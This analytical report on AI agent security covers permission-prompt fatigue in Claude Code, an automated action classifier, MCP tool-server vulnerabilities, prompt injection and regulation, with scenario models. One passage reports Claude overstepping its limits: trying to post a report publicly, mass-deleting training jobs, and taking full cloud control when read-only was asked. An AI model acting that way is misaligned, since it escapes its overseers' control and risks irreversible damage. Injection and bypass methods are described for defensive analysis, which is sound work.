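Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read the plans more closely.

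To test how well people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for coding tasks. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

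The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check had allowed, so adding human review to the check made almost no difference. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agent work longer without supervision. Still, the gap is so large that neither problem is likely to explain all of it.

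Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about commands. The Decoder reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises as they gain experience.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its apps. The new default reaches existing customers as soon as they start another session, whereas Amazon's new storage defaults protected only new buckets. But people who had already chosen a different setting keep it unless they accept an invitation to switch, so the change may miss many of those who had turned the checks off.

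The automated check can also fail. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the share the check missed from 12% to 7%. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, is a firmer limit. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says sandboxes take a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

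Companies seem to be reconsidering whether to remove people from the approval process. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports on a survey of organisations with autonomous agents. The share that let automated tests alone approve some changes to live systems, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect different respondents.

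### Central updates and self-hosted servers

When OpenAI or Anthropic improves a model that runs on its own computers, customers don't have to install anything. To fix a flaw in a self-hosted tool server, though, the developer has to release a patch and every owner has to install it.

Developers write patches fairly quickly once a flaw is public. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 flaws in 45 open-source tool servers. Half were command injection and two were SQL injection. Developers had fixed 41 of the flaws, after an average of 37.3 days. The 12 unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days.

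These figures can be turned into a repair rate by dividing the number of fixes by the total time that all the flaws were public:

```
time public = 41 x 37.3 + 12 x 92.3 = 2,637 days = 7.2 years
repair rate = 41 / 7.2 = 5.7 a year
half-life   = 0.693 / 5.7 = 0.12 years, or about 45 days
```

Veracode's half-life for flaws in its customers' code was 243 days, but the comparison makes flaws in tool servers look faster to fix than they are. Many of the 53 flaws were in popular projects, and researchers often wait for a patch before they publish a flaw. The calculation also covers only the time until a developer releases the patch, not the time until owners install it.

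Four of the 41 fixes did not work. One of these was for a flaw in Markdownify, a server that turns web pages into plain text files. An attacker could make the server fetch internal addresses, as in the Capital One theft. The developer added a check that rejected private addresses, but a user soon pointed out that attackers could get around it. Such checks can miss an ordinary domain name that points to a private address, a trick that Kimwolf's operators used on home networks.

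Langflow, a self-hosted program for building agents, also had an unsafe default. It turned on automatic login, so anyone who could reach the login address received full administrator access without an account (Trent, 2026, *MCP as the New Attack Surface*). Earlier fixes had shortened how long that access lasted, but Langflow still gave it to anyone who asked. IBM published the flaw in October 2026, and it affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.

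Changes to the protocol itself take at least a year. The July version of MCP marks several old features for removal but keeps them working for at least twelve months. This gives companies time to adapt, but it also lets servers built on the older rules run unchanged until mid-2027.

Shi and colleagues propose a stopgap that leaves the server's code unchanged. They rewrite each tool's description to warn the model about misuse, and have the model reconsider each call before making it. In their tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, this reduced successful attacks from 64% of 792 cases to a single case. Reconsideration alone reduced the rate to about 3%. Like a web application firewall, the stopgap leaves the flaw in place, and an attacker can bypass the model by connecting directly to the server.

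### What agents can reach

A flaw does more harm when the agent has more authority. Anthropic describes three actions that its automated check stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to shut down programs across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. No attacker prompted these actions, but a successful prompt injection could have used the same access.

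Most tools are less dangerous than these examples. Of 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined, 5% could run commands on a computer, 6% could open files and 7% could query a database. But an agent usually has several tools, and what it can do depends on the combination. Gartner advises companies to treat any agent that combines sensitive data, untrusted text and outside communication as a "no-go zone". Willison warns against the same combination.

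Such a policy works only if the company knows which agents it has. Microsoft reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents, many of them built by employees without technical training. Only 47% of organisations have security controls specifically for generative AI, and 29% of employees say they use agents that their employer has not approved. TalkTalk had the same problem with forgotten web pages that came from a corporate takeover, but agents are easier to lose track of because an employee can now create one in an afternoon.

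### Laws and standards

Most rules written specifically for agents are voluntary. The US National Security Agency published guidance on MCP in May 2026. In a comparison of that guidance with OWASP's list of ten MCP risks that Dhamsania describes, only two of the risks arise in the text an agent reads. The other eight involve things like credentials and permissions, where ordinary security engineering can help. Microsoft and the NSA both recommend placing a single gateway in front of all tool servers to check identities and keep records. David C bases his advice on a European standard for AI security, ETSI TS 104 223.

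From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose binding rules on secure defaults and updates for tool servers that companies sell in Europe. But the Act largely exempts open-source software published without a commercial purpose, so it will not cover many small tool servers.

The Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Regulators will have to decide what this means for agents, because prompt injection is a known weakness that nobody can completely remove. A strict reading could keep most agents off the market, while a looser one might only require makers to limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

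The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate them. That category covers software that screens job applicants, like the recruiter's system described earlier, but not an ordinary coding agent or email assistant. The British and Californian password rules apply to devices. A tool server without a login has much the same flaw as a camera with a shared password, but no such law covers it.

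### AI-driven discovery, patching and attack

AI has made finding flaws much faster for both attackers and defenders. Padilla notes that VIPER-MCP, a study of tool servers, scanned 39,884 GitHub repositories for dangerous paths through the code and had a language model draft attacks on them. Few organisations could pay people to read that much code. Attackers can run the same kind of search, but defenders can run it before they release the software.

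Writing the patch should also get easier. The repairs that Shi and colleagues examined changed about 204 lines in three or four files on average, well within the ability of current coding agents. But about one in ten of those repairs failed, so somebody still has to test new patches. Maintainers were already struggling to keep up in mid-2026, so automatic patching would help most if it reduced the work of checking patches as well as writing them.

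Neither kind of automation helps a server whose owner has forgotten about it. Attackers can use programs to analyze each new patch, identify the flaw it fixes and find servers that have not installed it. Maintained software is also vulnerable to automated attacks, as the LiteLLM case shows, but AI is likely to widen the security gap between maintained and unmaintained software.

It should also increase the number of new tool servers. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled from late 2025. If those agents use safe database libraries by default, as Rashidi's small study suggests, each new server may have fewer SQL injection flaws than older ones written by people. Rashidi's models did worse at running operating system commands safely, and command injection is the most common flaw in Shi and colleagues' sample.

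Automated attackers are useful for training models against prompt injection, as GPT-Red was for GPT-6 Astra. Criminals can build similar tools, but they can't retrain the model they are attacking, and its provider can replace it after they have tuned their attacks to it.

### A precedent for each kind of weakness

SQL injection is the best precedent for coding flaws in tool servers. Both have well-known fixes that a programmer must apply in each place where outside text enters a command. Reports of these flaws will probably rise for years, even as the average server has fewer of them. The main difference is speed, since developers of tool servers release patches within weeks and many servers disappear within days. The flaws that last will probably be in internal servers, which outside researchers can't scan.

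Cloud storage is a better guide to missing logins and excessive permissions. The current MCP rules resemble Amazon's newer credential service, which protected customers only if they chose to require it. Six years after its release, only about half of machines required it. Logins for tool servers are already more common. About a year after MCP added its first login rules, about 59% of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found had a login.

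Hosting companies could speed this up. Padilla notes that platforms such as Vercel and Hugging Face give a new tool server a public address without requiring a login. If they required a login by default, they would protect most new servers they host, as Amazon's defaults did for buckets. The MongoDB episode suggests that developers would turn the login off if it got in the way of normal use, and servers that offer public information have a good reason not to require one. A login would also do nothing about excessive permissions.

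Prompt injection has more in common with phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or making a payment. Phishing dates from the 1990s and has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because employees have to read messages from strangers and sometimes act on them. Companies filter email, train their staff, and limit the damage by requiring a second login step or a second person's approval for large payments. Most defences for agents are of the same kinds.

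Agents differ from employees in ways that help both defenders and attackers. A model provider can update every copy of its model faster than a company can retrain its whole workforce. But while employees differ from one another, copies of a model tend to fail in the same way, so an attack that works on one may work on millions. An employee who doubts an email can phone the sender, and an agent can ask its user, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that the user will often say yes without reading the question.

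If the comparison holds, models would resist a growing share of prompt injection attacks, attackers would send more of them, and losses would depend mainly on what agents can do without further approval. David C believes SQL injection peaked and then became rare, but prompt injection would not follow that pattern.

### Three scenarios for servers without a login

The debt model can show how much the choice of default matters. The calculation below is this reference's own, not a published forecast. It starts in mid-2026 with 20,000 public tool servers, of which 40% (8,000) let anyone in. Each server lasts two years on average (k = 0.5), and the total number grows at a continuous rate of 1 per year, reaching about 148,000 after two years.

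| Scenario | New servers with a login (c) | Repair rate (r) | Open servers in mid-2028 | Share of all servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins stay optional | 60% | 0.2 | 52,000 | 35% |
| Owners repair faster | 60% | 2 | 25,000 | 17% |
| Logins become the default | 95% | 0.2 | 8,300 | 5.6% |

A repair rate of 2 means owners add a login to the average open server within six months. Even this tenfold improvement leaves three times as many open servers as the better default does. But with the better default, attackers would still have about as many open servers to choose from in 2028 as in 2026, even though a tester would find one only a seventh as often.

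Slower growth would change the totals more than the ranking. If g is 0.4, the rate in McKinsey's survey, the optional scenario ends with about 15,000 open servers and the default scenario with about 3,600. These totals are not forecasts of breaches, because many open servers have nothing worth stealing.

Prompt injection needs a different calculation, because every agent has the weakness to some degree. Suppose ten million agents each meet ten planted instructions a year, 0.2% of the instructions work, and a quarter of the agents can do serious damage. By 2028 the number of agents has grown at a rate of 1, and better models have reduced the success rate tenfold:

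```
serious successes = agents x instructions per agent
                    x success rate x share with dangerous access

2026:                         10 million x  10 x 0.2%  x 25% =  50,000
2028:                         74 million x  10 x 0.02% x 25% =  37,000
2028, more attacks:           74 million x 100 x 0.02% x 25% = 370,000
2028, more attacks, less
      access:                 74 million x 100 x 0.02% x  5% =  74,000
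```

The success rate is close to OpenAI's measured 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, but the other inputs are guesses. The calculation shows that growth can offset most of a tenfold improvement in the models. If attackers respond by sending ten times as many instructions, the harm rises sevenfold unless companies also restrict what their agents can do.

### What to look for by 2028

If the share of tool servers without a login changed, a scan that also recorded each server's age would show why, which the overall share alone would not. The table gives the share of servers without a login that each of the three scenarios predicts for each age group in mid-2028.

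| Scenario | New servers | One year old | In use since before mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins stay optional | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Owners repair faster | 40% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Logins become the default | 5% | 4% | 27% |

Repeating Zhou and colleagues' scan every few months and recording when each server first appeared could provide most of this. The scan would have to identify servers by more than their address, since some change hosts. An earlier sign would be a decision by the MCP maintainers or the large hosting platforms to require logins for remote servers.

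For coding flaws, the most useful number would be how long owners of self-hosted servers take to install a patch. If developers keep releasing patches within weeks but most servers still run the vulnerable version a year later, tool servers will have the same problem as Elasticsearch.

For prompt injection, outside testers would need to attack each new generation of models with fresh, adaptive methods and the same budget every year. Their success rates could be compared with the number of confirmed thefts that began with planted text, and with the losses. If attacks and thefts both fell, better models would be containing the problem. If attacks succeeded less often in tests while losses grew, the phishing comparison would look right, and companies would get more protection from limiting what their agents can reach than from waiting for the next model. If both rose, that would support David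 C's warning. Gartner's forecast that agent abuse will cause a quarter of corporate breaches by 2028 could be checked in the same year if breach investigators start recording whether an agent was involved and what it had read.
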